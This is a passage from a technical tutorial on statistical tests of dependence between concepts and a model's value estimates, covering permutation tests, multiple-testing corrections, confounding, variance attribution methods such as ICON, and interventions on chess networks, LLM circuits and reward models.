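p = (b + 1)/(B + 1).

If C and V are independent, the real pairing is no more likely than any shuffled one to have the highest score, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible pairings, so p can never be 0.

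Suppose a sample from the small example has two lost, two drawn and two won positions, and the concept "decisive position" is absent only from the two draws. There are only 15 ways to choose which two positions lack the concept, so we can list them all instead of shuffling at random.

| Positions without the concept | Ways | dCor² |
|---|---|---|
| two losses or two wins | 2 | 0.79 |
| two draws (the real data) | 1 | 0.32 |
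| one draw and one decisive position | 8 | 0.20 |
| one loss and one win | 4 | 0.08 |

Three of the 15 arrangements score at least 0.32, so p = 3/15 = 0.2. The dependence is certain by construction, but six positions are too few to show it. With 12 positions in the same proportions, p would be 0.07, and with 18 it would be 0.03, although dCor² is 0.316 in all three cases.

The average score over the 15 arrangements is 0.25, which is the chance level for this sample. Chance levels differ between measures, sample sizes and concepts, so the same score can be stronger evidence in one case than in another. With 500 positions and normal variables, an R² of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.025, while a dCor² of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.09. The permutation test compares each score with its own chance level. The shuffled scores have the same bias that the original score would have under independence,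 so the test works with both the standard and the corrected estimators.

Gretton and co-authors proposed a faster approximation for HSIC in 2007. It estimates HSIC's mean and variance under independence directly from the two kernel matrices, then fits a gamma distribution with shape mean²/variance and scale variance/mean. The p-value is the share of that distribution above the observed score. For the dCor² of 0.01 above, a gamma distribution with the right mean and variance gives a p-value of 0.10 instead of 0.09. The approximation is less reliable for very small p-values, which matter most when there are many concepts to test.

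### Significance is not importance

With enough data, almost any dependence becomes statistically significant. In 100,000 independent positions, a correlation of 0.01 has a p-value of about 0.002, even though the concept accounts for only 0.01% of V's variance, which is too little to call it important to the model. Researchers therefore need to report the score and its standard error with the p-value, and ideally a minimum score that they chose in advance as large enough to matter.

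The opposite mistake is to apply one cut-off to every score regardless of sample size. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises this practice in audits that compare how an algorithm treats different groups of people. Fixed cut-offs often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. His alternative includes calculating the smallest disparity that an audit could detect in a group of a given size.

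By the same calculation, a non-significant result for a rare concept is compatible with a large effect. In the earlier sample of 1,000 positions with only 10 examples of the concept, a shift in the average of V must be at least 0.9 standard deviations for a test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 500 positions had the concept and 500 did not, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations would be enough.

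### Positions from the same game

Shuffling single positions is valid only if the positions are independent. Data on value estimates often violate this assumption, because researchers record many positions from each game or episode. A player who is a rook up on move 30 is usually still a rook up on move 31, and V, measured from that player's side, has hardly changed. Fifty positions from one game may therefore contain little more information than a handful.

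Suppose there are 100 games with 50 positions each, and C and V are unrelated. Let r_C and r_V be the shares of each variable's variance that lie between games rather than within them. For m positions per game, the standard deviation of the correlation is larger than shuffling suggests by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1) × r_C × r_V).

If both shares are one half, the factor is 3.6, and a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a 59% rate instead. If both variables are constant within each game, the rate is 78%. With shares of one half and only 10 positions recorded per game, it is still 28%. HSIC and distance correlation have the same problem, because naive shuffling breaks up the long runs of similar values that make chance agreement likely.

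The remedy is to shuffle whole games, pairing the complete sequence of C from one game with the complete sequence of V from another, which preserves the runs in both. If the games differ in length, the researcher can cut them all to the same length or exchange sequences only between games of similar length. If the concept is constant throughout a game, such as which opening the players chose, shuffling whole games amounts to shuffling the concept's labels among games.

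Whole-game shuffling also slightly changes the hypothesis being tested. As a game goes on, pieces disappear and V tends to move away from 0, so the number of pieces and V are dependent through the move number. When the exchanged sequences are aligned by move number, the shuffled data keep this dependence, so a significant result means that C and V are related beyond their shared trend over the game.

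The number of games limits how small the p-value can be. Five games can be paired in 120 ways, so p can't fall below 1/120, however many positions each game contains. For an agent that runs in one long episode, a common substitute is to shift the whole sequence of C by a random number of steps, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This works only if each sequence behaves roughly the same way throughout the episode.

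Standard errors should also treat the game as the unit. A researcher can use the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each game left out in turn. With G games, the standard error is √[(G − 1)/G × S], where S is the sum of the squared deviations of these scores from their average. If the database is large enough, taking one position per game avoids these complications.

### Testing many concepts

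If a researcher tests 100 concepts that have nothing to do with V, about five will have p-values below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 concepts would need a p-value of at most 0.0005. Reaching that level takes at least 1,999 shuffles, since the lowest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1).

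Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict when the aim is to choose concepts for further study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected concepts. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and selects the k concepts with the lowest p-values.

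For example, suppose five concepts have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.039 and 0.20. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure selects the first four concepts. Bonferroni requires each p-value to be at most 0.01 and selects only the first. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Chess concepts overlap in more complicated ways, but a stricter version of the procedure covers any kind of dependence.

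In another method, the researcher applies each shuffle of V to all the concepts at once and records the highest score among them. A concept is significant if its real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. Closely related concepts tend to have high scores in the same shuffles, so this test is less strict than Bonferroni when concepts overlap. However, the concepts need similar chance levels, or the one with the highest chance level will produce most of the maxima.

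Trying several measures, bandwidths, layers or training checkpoints also multiplies the number of tests. Someone who runs HSIC at five bandwidths and reports the best p-value has run five tests. The method of maxima also corrects for this, provided every shuffle repeats the search over bandwidths.

### Which relations each measure detects

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a dependence that exists. *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets* (2011) introduced the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which is the highest normalised mutual information found across many grids laid over a scatter plot. In a comment on that paper, Simon and Tibshirani made an influential early comparison of the power of MIC, distance correlation and Pearson correlation. They simulated eight kinds of relation, including a line, a parabola, a circle and two sine waves, with 320 points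 per sample and increasing noise. Distance correlation had more power than MIC for every relation except the high-frequency sine wave, and Pearson correlation had more power than MIC for a linear relation. The comparison did not include HSIC.

A much larger study, *Deep-testing* (Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou, 2026), does include it. The study compared 19 existing tests with neural networks trained to recognise dependence. It simulated 20 shapes of relation at sample sizes from 30 to 400, drawing 1,000 samples for each combination with random amounts of noise. All the tests used ranks, so Spearman's correlation takes the place of R², and the results for distance correlation and HSIC apply to their rank versions.

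Using ranks also made shuffling unnecessary. The ranks of two independent continuous variables always have the same joint distribution for a given sample size, so Geenens and colleagues simulated 50,000 independent samples of each size and used the resulting cut-offs throughout. This shortcut doesn't work for yes-or-no concepts, which have too many ties.

The table shows the power of four tests at the 5% level with 200 points. The last column is for a network that received an image of the scatter plot and the 19 other test results.

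| Shape | Spearman | dCor | HSIC | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exponential curve | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| crescent | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| triangle | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| separate clusters | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| circles | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| cross | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| diamond | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the amount of noise differed between shapes. The cross is two lines, one rising and one falling. Material and V form this pattern when measured from mismatched perspectives. In the diamond, V varies most when the concept score is near the middle of its range and least at the extremes. Spearman's power for the diamond is below the 5% a useless test would reach, because the diamond has no points in the corners of the plot, where both variables are extreme. Without those points,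 the correlation varies less between samples than it would under independence.

A general measure loses little power when the relation is simple. For a linear relation and only 30 points, Spearman correlation had a power of 0.82, distance correlation 0.80 and HSIC 0.75.

HSIC did at least as well as distance correlation for most of the shapes in the table. This seems to contradict Sejdinovic and colleagues, who found that distance covariance beat HSIC with the median heuristic. But the two studies tested different shapes, and Geenens and colleagues used the version of the heuristic with the smaller bandwidth. Neither result justifies a general ranking of the two measures.

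The network had the highest average power for every sample size up to 300, and at 400 it tied with a smaller network that used only the test results. At 100 points its average was 0.86, compared with 0.82 for the best existing test, which compares ranks of distances. It had trained on the same 20 shapes, but it also did best overall on six new ones. It tests whether there is dependence but doesn't give an interpretable measure of its strength, so it could complement R², HSIC and distance correlation but not replace them.

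### Why long activation vectors are harder

Comparing V with a whole layer of activations is harder than comparing two single numbers, as these simulations do. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance Based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests in High Dimensions* (2015), Ramdas and colleagues found that, contrary to a common belief, kernel and distance tests lose power as the number of components grows, if the size of the difference to be detected stays fixed. The error of the estimates may not grow with the number of components, but the true score can shrink. Some earlier experiments had hidden the loss of power by making the difference larger as they added components.

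When two vectors have very many components, these tests detect only linear dependence between them. Zhu and colleagues showed this in *Distance-based and RKHS-based Dependence Metrics in High Dimension*, and they attribute it to all pairs of points being about equally far apart. For one standard normal variable, the distance between two random points has a standard deviation of 76% of its average. For 16,384 independent variables of this kind, the number of activations in a layer of AlphaZero, it is 0.55%. Over such a narrow range, any smooth function of the distance is almost a linear function of the squared distance, and centring turns squared distances into a linear kernel. A Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic behaves the same way.

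Part of this result carries over when only one variable has many dimensions. The distances in V remain informative, so distance correlation can still detect an activation whose average rises and then falls as V increases. It will almost entirely miss an activation whose average is the same at every value of V, even if V is the square of that activation. Linear relations also get low scores. If V depends on one of 16,384 independent activations, the dCor² between V and the layer is at most about 1/√16,384, or 0.008.

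Real activations are correlated, so they behave like a vector with fewer dimensions and the test loses less power. Even so, a non-significant result for a whole layer is weak evidence of independence. Testing single activations or a few chosen directions avoids this problem but requires a correction for multiple tests.

### A test of circuits

Two papers from 2024 introduced kernel tests of independence to interpretability. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) studied circuits, which are small parts of a language model that researchers believe carry out a particular task. If a circuit alone carries out the task, the rest of the model should perform no better on inputs where the full model scores well than on inputs where it scores poorly. They therefore removed the circuit, scored the remaining network and the full model on the same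 inputs, and tested the two sets of scores for independence with HSIC and a permutation test.

| Circuit | HSIC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| two circuits built by hand | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | 0.001 | 0.669 |
| indirect object identification | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Python docstrings | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| greater-than (completing a range of years) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The raw HSIC scores cannot be used to compare these circuits. A score of 0.001 has a p-value of 0.669 for one circuit and 0.01 for two others, and scores that round to 0.000 have both the highest and the lowest p-values. The lowest is exactly 0, which is possible because Shi and colleagues divide the number of higher-scoring shuffles by the total number of shuffles, B, without adding 1.

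In this test, a circuit passes if the p-value is high. The induction circuit and the two artificial ones passed, while the other three failed. But a high p-value can also result from low power, and the induction task used only 40 text sequences. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their test misses a real dependence. The failures are firmer evidence than the passes. They indicate that the remaining network still carries information relevant to the task, though the p-values don't show how much.

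### Sequential tests of concepts

Teneggi and Sulam, in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, tested whether an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", depends on a concept, such as "tail". They scored the concept by projecting the classifier's internal representation of the image onto a vector for the concept. They prove that a linear classifier's output can depend on this concept score even if the classifier's weight vector is at right angles to the concept vector.

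Their method replaces the p-value with a series of bets. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the method takes a real pair, consisting of one image's class score and concept score, and a false pair that combines values from different images. A function learned from the earlier rounds rates both pairs, and the bettor wins if the real pair gets the higher rating. The wealth changes according to

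new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × payoff),

where both the stake and the payoff lie between −1 and 1. If the class score and the concept are independent, real and false pairs follow the same distribution, so the bets are fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, and reaching 20 counts as significant at the 5% level. The underlying function comes from the maximum mean discrepancy between the real and the false pairs, whose square is HSIC.

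The researcher can check the result after every round and stop as soon as it is significant. Doing the same with an ordinary permutation test would raise the rate of false positives. The test also ends sooner when dependence is strong. A bettor who gains 25% per round needs 14 rounds to reach 20 times the starting money, and one who gains 5% needs 62. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how soon the test ends, arguing that p-values can't be used for ranking because they don't measure effect size. They note that guarantees about the stopping times are still an open question. The ranking also depends on the kernel, as rankings by HSIC do.

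The conditional version tests whether a concept adds anything to the others. "Stick" may often occur with the class "dog" but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. In the false data, the class score and all the other concepts stay the same, and only the tested concept changes, to a random value drawn from its distribution given the others. For chess, this might be a mobility score typical of positions with the same material and king safety. Drawing such values requires a model of how the concepts vary together, and a poor model can create false positives. Teneggi and Sulam kept this manageable by testing at most about 20 concepts at a time.

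They applied both versions of the test to eight vision-language models and a dataset of animal photographs, with a correction for the false discovery rate. They then compared the ten highest-ranked concepts for each animal with human annotations of its traits. The F1 score was 0.65 for the ordinary test, 0.57 for the conditional test and 0.53 for a method that approximates the classifier with a linear model of concepts. The annotations are an imperfect standard because they record which traits an animal has, not which ones affect the model's output. The conditional test may score lower partly because it correctly discards traits that are real but redundant.

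In 2026, Ferrara described a method for a similar question that doesn't need to draw replacement values. It tests whether an opaque ranking, for example of job applicants, depends on gender beyond what legitimate features such as education explain. It uses kernels to remove the part of both the ranking and gender that the legitimate features predict, then measures the remaining dependence with distance correlation. A chess researcher could use it to test whether V depends on mobility beyond what material explains.

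## Does a high score show that the model uses the concept?

A high R², HSIC or distance correlation shows that a concept C and the value estimate V vary together in the sampled inputs. The model may use C to compute V, or it may respond to something else that tends to occur alongside C, which in chess is often material. A player who is ahead in material usually also has more mobility and more threats, so mobility and threats can both score well even for a model that only counts pieces.

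### Confounders

Suppose C is mobility, and C and V each have a correlation of 0.8 with the material balance M but are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which gives an R² of 0.41. If all three variables are normal, dCor² is 0.35. These are true values, so a larger sample wouldn't lower them, and a permutation test would correctly find dependence. Yet among positions with equal material, mobility doesn't help to predict V. M is a confounder, a third variable that affects both the concept and the value estimate.

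Confounding is easier to study here than in medicine, because the model computes V from the position alone. Any confounder must therefore be a property of the position, which a researcher can in principle measure. Deciding which properties to hold fixed is harder. C is also a function of the position, so if the entire position were held fixed, neither C nor V could vary.

### Partial R²

The simplest way to hold material fixed is to regress V on M, regress C on M, and correlate the residuals, which are the parts that M doesn't predict. With r for the ordinary correlations, the result is

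partial correlation = (r_CV − r_CM × r_VM) / √((1 − r_CM²)(1 − r_VM²)).

In the example, the numerator is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. The square of this correlation is the partial R², the share of the variance in V left unexplained by M that C accounts for. Some papers, including *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026), use the same name for the drop in R² when C is removed from the full regression. That drop is a share of V's total variance, and "unique share" is a clearer name for it.

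Partial R² assumes that C and V are linearly related to M. If both instead correlate 0.8 with M² and are otherwise unrelated, and M is symmetric around 0, a linear regression on M removes none of the correlation between C and V, so the partial R² stays at 0.41. Flexible regressions solve this problem if there is enough data.

It also assumes that the researcher has measured the right M. For instance, the network may assign pieces different values from the textbook ones. If the recorded material balance accounts for 80% of the variance of the balance the network uses, the partial R² in the first example is 0.07 instead of 0.

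### Partial distance correlation and conditional kernel measures

As *Mark distance correlation functions* (2026) points out, distance correlation doesn't separate direct dependence from dependence through a third variable. Székely and Rizzo developed a partial version for this purpose. It treats each table of centred distances as one long vector. From the vectors for V and C it subtracts the part that is proportional to the vector for M, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two remainders. If d stands for dCor², this works out as

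partial distance correlation = (d_CV − d_CM × d_VM) / √((1 − d_CM²)(1 − d_VM²)).

For normal variables with a correlation of 0.8, d is 0.570. The partial distance correlation in the example is then (0.348 − 0.325)/(1 − 0.325), or about 0.03. It isn't 0, even though C and V are independent once M is known. The method subtracts a multiple of one distance table from another, which isn't the same as predicting V from M. A partial distance correlation slightly above 0 is therefore weak evidence of a direct relation, even when it is statistically significant.

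Conditional kernel measures come closer to testing conditional independence. *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) proposed the KCI test, which assumes no particular shape for the relations. The measure takes each feature of V and of C and subtracts the feature's average at the given level of M. It then multiplies the remainders for V and C by each other and by features of M, and averages the products. According to *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024), these averages are all 0 exactly when C and V are independent given M, provided the kernels are suitable.

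The features of M keep positive and negative covariances from cancelling. Suppose C counts the pieces that the players have exchanged. Exchanges tend to help the player who is ahead and hurt the player who is behind, so C and V have a positive covariance at some levels of M and a negative one at others. Averaging the products of residuals over all levels of M could therefore give 0.

The bandwidth for M determines how well the measure separates these levels. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) analyzes a case where the covariance varies as a sine wave with the third variable. If M is standard normal and the covariance at each level is sin(M), the same derivation gives a score of 0.022 with a bandwidth of 0.1, 0.101 with a bandwidth of 1, and 0.004 with a bandwidth of 10, even though the dependence is the same in all three cases.

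*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* explains that the greater difficulty is estimating the averages at each level of M. If the regressions in the mobility example leave a tenth of M's effect in both C and V, the residuals have a correlation of only 0.017, but with 100,000 positions this is more than five standard errors from 0. A small error in the regressions can therefore produce a very significant result when the sample is large. Teneggi and Sulam's conditional sequential test has a similar weakness, because it needs a model of how C varies with the other concepts.

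No method can separate the effects of variables that almost always change together. For example, to learn what an extra queen contributes when material is equal, a researcher needs chess positions where the opponent has other pieces to make up for the queen, and these are uncommon.

### Dividing the credit among correlated concepts

A researcher may want to divide the explained variance of V among several concepts rather than ask whether a concept adds anything. Suppose V has a correlation of 0.8 with material and 0.7 with mobility, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Together they explain 65% of V's variance, which can be divided between them in several ways.

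| Rule | Material | Mobility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² of each concept alone | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| unique share | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Shapley share | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| strongest concept first | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

If two concepts are correlated, scoring each one alone counts their shared variance twice. A concept's unique share, the R² it adds to a regression that already includes the other concepts, leaves that variance out. Two versions of the same concept could therefore each score near zero, even if the concept matters more than any other. Like the weights in AlphaZero's value regression, the unique share depends on which other concepts are in the regression.

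A concept's Shapley share, which comes from game theory, is the average increase in R² from adding that concept to the regression, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts. Mobility adds 0.49 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second, so its share is 0.25. This rule treats all concepts equally, but it also gives credit to a concept that is related to the output only through another concept. In the confounding example, mobility has no relation to V beyond material, but its Shapley share is still 0.20.

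Putting the strongest concept first avoids most of that, but the results can be unstable. If material and mobility had correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 with V, material would get 0.50 and mobility 0.05. A slightly different sample could put mobility first, and mobility would then get nearly all of the credit.

### The ICON decomposition

ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, extends the strongest-first rule to whole layers of a network. It takes a layer's activations, a list of concepts and the true outcome the network is meant to predict, such as a diagnosis. It uses partial least squares to find the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the concepts that have the highest covariance with each other. ICON then removes this pair from the data and searches for the next, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

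For each pair, ICON then regresses the sum of activations on the concepts, adding them one at a time and starting with the one that has the largest weight. It credits each concept with the additional variance it explains beyond the concepts before it. Summing these amounts over the pairs gives each concept's share of the layer's variance, and the rest is unexplained.

ICON therefore divides up the variance of the activations, not of the output. A concept can account for much of an internal layer's variance without affecting the output, because later layers may discard it. The two variances are the same only at the last layer, where the activation is the output. If that output is a single number such as V, ICON needs only one pair and gives the last row of the table.

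Rane and colleagues tested the method on simulated images for which they knew what each concept contributed. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images, and many of the others only correlated with one of those 15. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 30 concepts and 500 images. The error in the table is 0 if a method divides the credit among the concepts exactly right and 1 if it gets everything wrong.

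| Layer | Error of ICON | Lowest error of another method |
|---|---|---|
| two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (R² of each concept alone) |
| one before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique share) |
| output | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique share) |

ICON did much better on the internal layers, but on the output the unique share from an ordinary regression was slightly more accurate. The simpler method may therefore be enough for relating concepts to V. Confounding strongly affected scores that treat each concept alone. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the average R² share of the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 16, compared with at most 1.2 with ICON.

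A second test used a network that predicts people's age from brain scans. Linear probes ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, followed by sex. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and almost nothing to the other two, leaving about 22% unexplained. Rane and colleagues then checked eight concepts besides age. For each one, they used flexible regressions to remove the influence of age and the other seven from both the concept and the prediction, then correlated the residuals. The three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age were the only ones to pass a threshold corrected for multiple tests. The agreement is slightly weaker than this suggests, because blood pressure narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.0065 against 0.0063) and ICON's scores for the three were all below 0.5% of the variance.

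ICON assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly. The share that ICON leaves unexplained includes both concepts missing from the list and concepts encoded nonlinearly, and Rane and colleagues can't yet tell the two apart.

### The inputs and the labels

Every score depends on the inputs sampled, so the same model can score differently on two datasets. Suppose an engine computes its evaluation as M + K, where M measures material, K measures the attack on the opponent's king, and both terms have a standard deviation of 1. In random positions, M and K might be independent. But strong players rarely give up material without compensation, so in their games a material deficit often comes with an attack. This pattern could be even stronger in self-play between strong engines. The table uses invented correlations to show the effect.

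| Positions | Correlation of M and K | R² of material alone | Unique share of material |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| expert games | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| self-play | −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The engine gives material the same weight in all three rows. R² falls because the attack offsets the missing material, and the unique share rises because the effect of material can be detected only when K is held fixed. The Shapley share stays at 0.50 only because the two terms are symmetrical here.

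Rane and colleagues observed a similar effect with a classifier of skin lesions. They pasted the round black frame of a microscope lens into some of the test images that showed melanoma. The classifier had never seen such frames in training, so it couldn't have learned to rely on them. When the correlation between frames and melanoma in the test data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe score for the frame also rose, up to 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses, even though the classifier hadn't changed. ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers.

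Errors in the concept labels also affect the score. Random errors lower R², most severely for rare concepts, while errors related to V can create dependence. Suppose a player who has seen the engine's evaluation labels positions for a weak king, a concept unrelated to V in this sample. The player wrongly marks a fifth of the safe kings as weak when V is below average, and a fifth of the weak kings as safe otherwise. Only 10% of the labels are wrong, but if V is normally distributed, R² rises from 0 to about 0.025, which would be highly significant with a few thousand positions. Hiding V from the labelers prevents this.

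### Withholding a concept from training

In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson intervened on the training data of Stockfish's neural network. They trained one network on all the data and six others on data from which they had removed every position with a particular concept. Each restricted network then played 9,000 games against the regular one. They measured the concept's importance by the loss of playing strength in Elo rating points.

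| Withheld concept | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| only one player has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| only one player has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| only one player has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

The last concept was a control that the researchers expected to be useless, and withholding it didn't significantly reduce Elo. They also trained probes to predict each concept from the regular network's activations. Probe accuracy correlated with Elo loss at 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a small neural network. With only six concepts, unrelated quantities would produce correlations this large at least 10% of the time. Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the pair of bishops and the pair of knights, although withholding the bishops reduced Elo about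 twice as much.

Pálsson and Björnsson got a more informative measure by comparing networks. They probed each restricted network for the concept missing from its training, and subtracted the probe's accuracy from the accuracy on the regular network. With the neural probe, this difference correlated with the Elo loss at 0.92. Training on positions where a concept occurs apparently helps a network encode important concepts better, but hardly changes the probe's accuracy for less important ones. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, a common baseline, gave a correlation of only 0.72.

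Withholding a concept from a network's training data also changed how the network evaluated positions. In a linear regression of the evaluation on piece counts, the queen's value was about half a pawn lower for the network trained without positions in which only one player had a queen. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop.

The study shows that a concept can have a good observational score but little practical importance, though it doesn't test R², HSIC or distance correlation between concepts and V. Its own measure also has limits. Removing positions removes everything they have in common, so Pálsson and Björnsson caution that they may have removed other useful concepts too. The Elo loss also depends on how often the concept arises in games. Retraining measures what a network gains from learning about a concept, which may differ from how a finished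 network uses it in a given position.

### Masking the input at random

HSIC can measure an effect directly if the researcher randomises the variable. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) do this for image classifiers in *Making Sense of Dependence*. They divide one image into a 7 × 7 grid and independently keep or black out each of the 49 patches with equal probability. They repeat this to make 764 or 1,536 masked images, record the classifier's score for each, and compute HSIC between each patch's state (kept or blacked out) and the scores.

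The coin tosses are independent of each other and of everything in the image, so no confounder can link a patch's visibility to the output. If the classifier's score depends on whether a patch is visible, then hiding the patch must have changed the score. This causal reading comes entirely from the randomisation, since the HSIC formula is the ordinary one. The design also removes the problem of rare concepts. Every patch is visible half of the time, so raw HSIC ranks the patches by the maximum mean discrepancy alone.

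Masking many patches at once can also detect patches that substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier recognises a cat if either of two patches shows an ear. Hiding one patch at a time would never change its answer, so both patches would seem useless. With random masks, the classifier always recognises the cat when one ear is visible and recognises it half of the time when that ear is hidden, so each patch has an R² of 1/3.

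In tests on 1,000 photographs, the method ran about eight times faster than RISE, an established masking method. It did better on a test that deletes the most important regions first and worse on one that adds them first to an empty image.

Doing the same with a concept such as mobility is harder, because nobody can switch mobility on and off by itself. Removing a rook from a chess position changes material, mobility and king safety all at once. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) argues against deletion because it is unclear how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and because the altered inputs may be so unrealistic that the model behaves unpredictably. A board without a king would be one such input. A randomised score therefore shows the effect of the mask, and how much it shows about the concept depends on what else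 the mask changed.

### Adding a concept to a reward model

Another intervention changes the activations instead of the input. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies it to reward models, which score a language model's responses and so resemble value estimates. The score is r = w·h + b, where h is the vector of final activations, w is the reward direction and b is a constant. The software finds a direction for each concept from the average difference in activations between texts that show the concept and texts that don't. The concept's alignment is the cosine of the angle between this direction and w. Its causal slope is the change in r per unit of this direction added to the activations.

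| Concept | Alignment | Causal slope | Slope / alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

Agreement between an observational score and an intervention is almost guaranteed at the final layer, where the software works by default, so these results for a model called Skywork are weaker evidence than they appear. Adding α units of a direction v to h changes w·h by α times the length of w times the cosine between v and w. Apart from the effect of a normalisation step just before the score, the slope of the score against α must therefore be proportional to the alignment between v and w, and even a random direction would give a nearly straight line. Adding the concept at an earlier layer,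 or rewriting the text, would be a more independent test.

Confidence and hedging are roughly opposites, yet adding either direction raises the reward. The example texts probably differ in more than the named concept, and if so, the intervention adds those other differences too. Confounding can therefore affect an intervention built from observed contrasts.

In a more independent comparison, Nadaf calculated how much each of 64 model components contributes to the reward through w, then replaced each component's activations with those from a worse response and recorded how far the reward changed. The rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for a second model. In one case the last layers contributed most, but replacing the first layer's activations had by far the largest effect. Each average covers only three correlations, one per pair of responses,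 so the exact values mean little, but they suggest that a component's contribution doesn't reliably predict how much the reward changes when that component changes.

### What observational scores are good for

Interventions take much more computation than scores. Nadaf reports about 10 seconds to calculate the contributions for one pair of responses and about 30 minutes to replace all 64 components in turn. Pálsson and Björnsson had to train a new network for every concept. R² takes little computation and requires no access to the model's weights or activations, so an outsider can compute it for a commercial chess engine that only reports its evaluations.

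Scores are therefore useful for choosing which concepts to test with an intervention. Rane and colleagues did this with a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Of 30 concepts, ICON picked out the person's sex, which was correlated with binge drinking in the data, as the one the output mostly followed. When they retrained the network on a sample without that correlation, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which is evidence that most of the network's advantage over guessing had depended on sex.

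Some questions don't require an intervention. For example, someone who wants to know in which positions an engine tends to be optimistic needs to know how V varies with the concept, whatever the reason.

### Why a low score doesn't prove disuse

Selecting concepts by score can miss some that the model relies on. In the small example, suppose the network computes C, which marks the decisive positions, and separately computes S, which is 1 if the player to move stands better and −1 if the opponent does. It then multiplies them to get V = C × S. The network uses C for every position, and switching C between 0 and 1 always changes V, but R² is still 0.

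HSIC and distance correlation detect this dependence, but they still miss pure interactions when computed for one concept at a time, as in the earlier example where V is 1 only if exactly one of two concepts is present. To find such interactions, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux compute HSIC for two patches together and subtract the two separate scores, with a kernel chosen so that the remainder contains only the interaction. For a photograph of a puma, the interaction between its left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, near the eye, scored 8.2. They picked this image as an illustration, and not every image showed interactions this large.

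Effects can also cancel because of correlations in the data. In the engine that computes M + K, the R² of material alone is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation of M and K. If players gave up material only for an attack of almost equal value, r would be close to −1 and R² close to 0, even though the engine always adds M to its output. Holding K fixed would reveal the effect of material, but only if the researcher had measured K.

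An intervention that has no effect isn't conclusive either. Nadaf attributes the small effects of replacing late components to redundancy, since parallel parts of the network can compensate for the changed component. If a network computes a concept in two places, it could still use the concept after one of them is removed.
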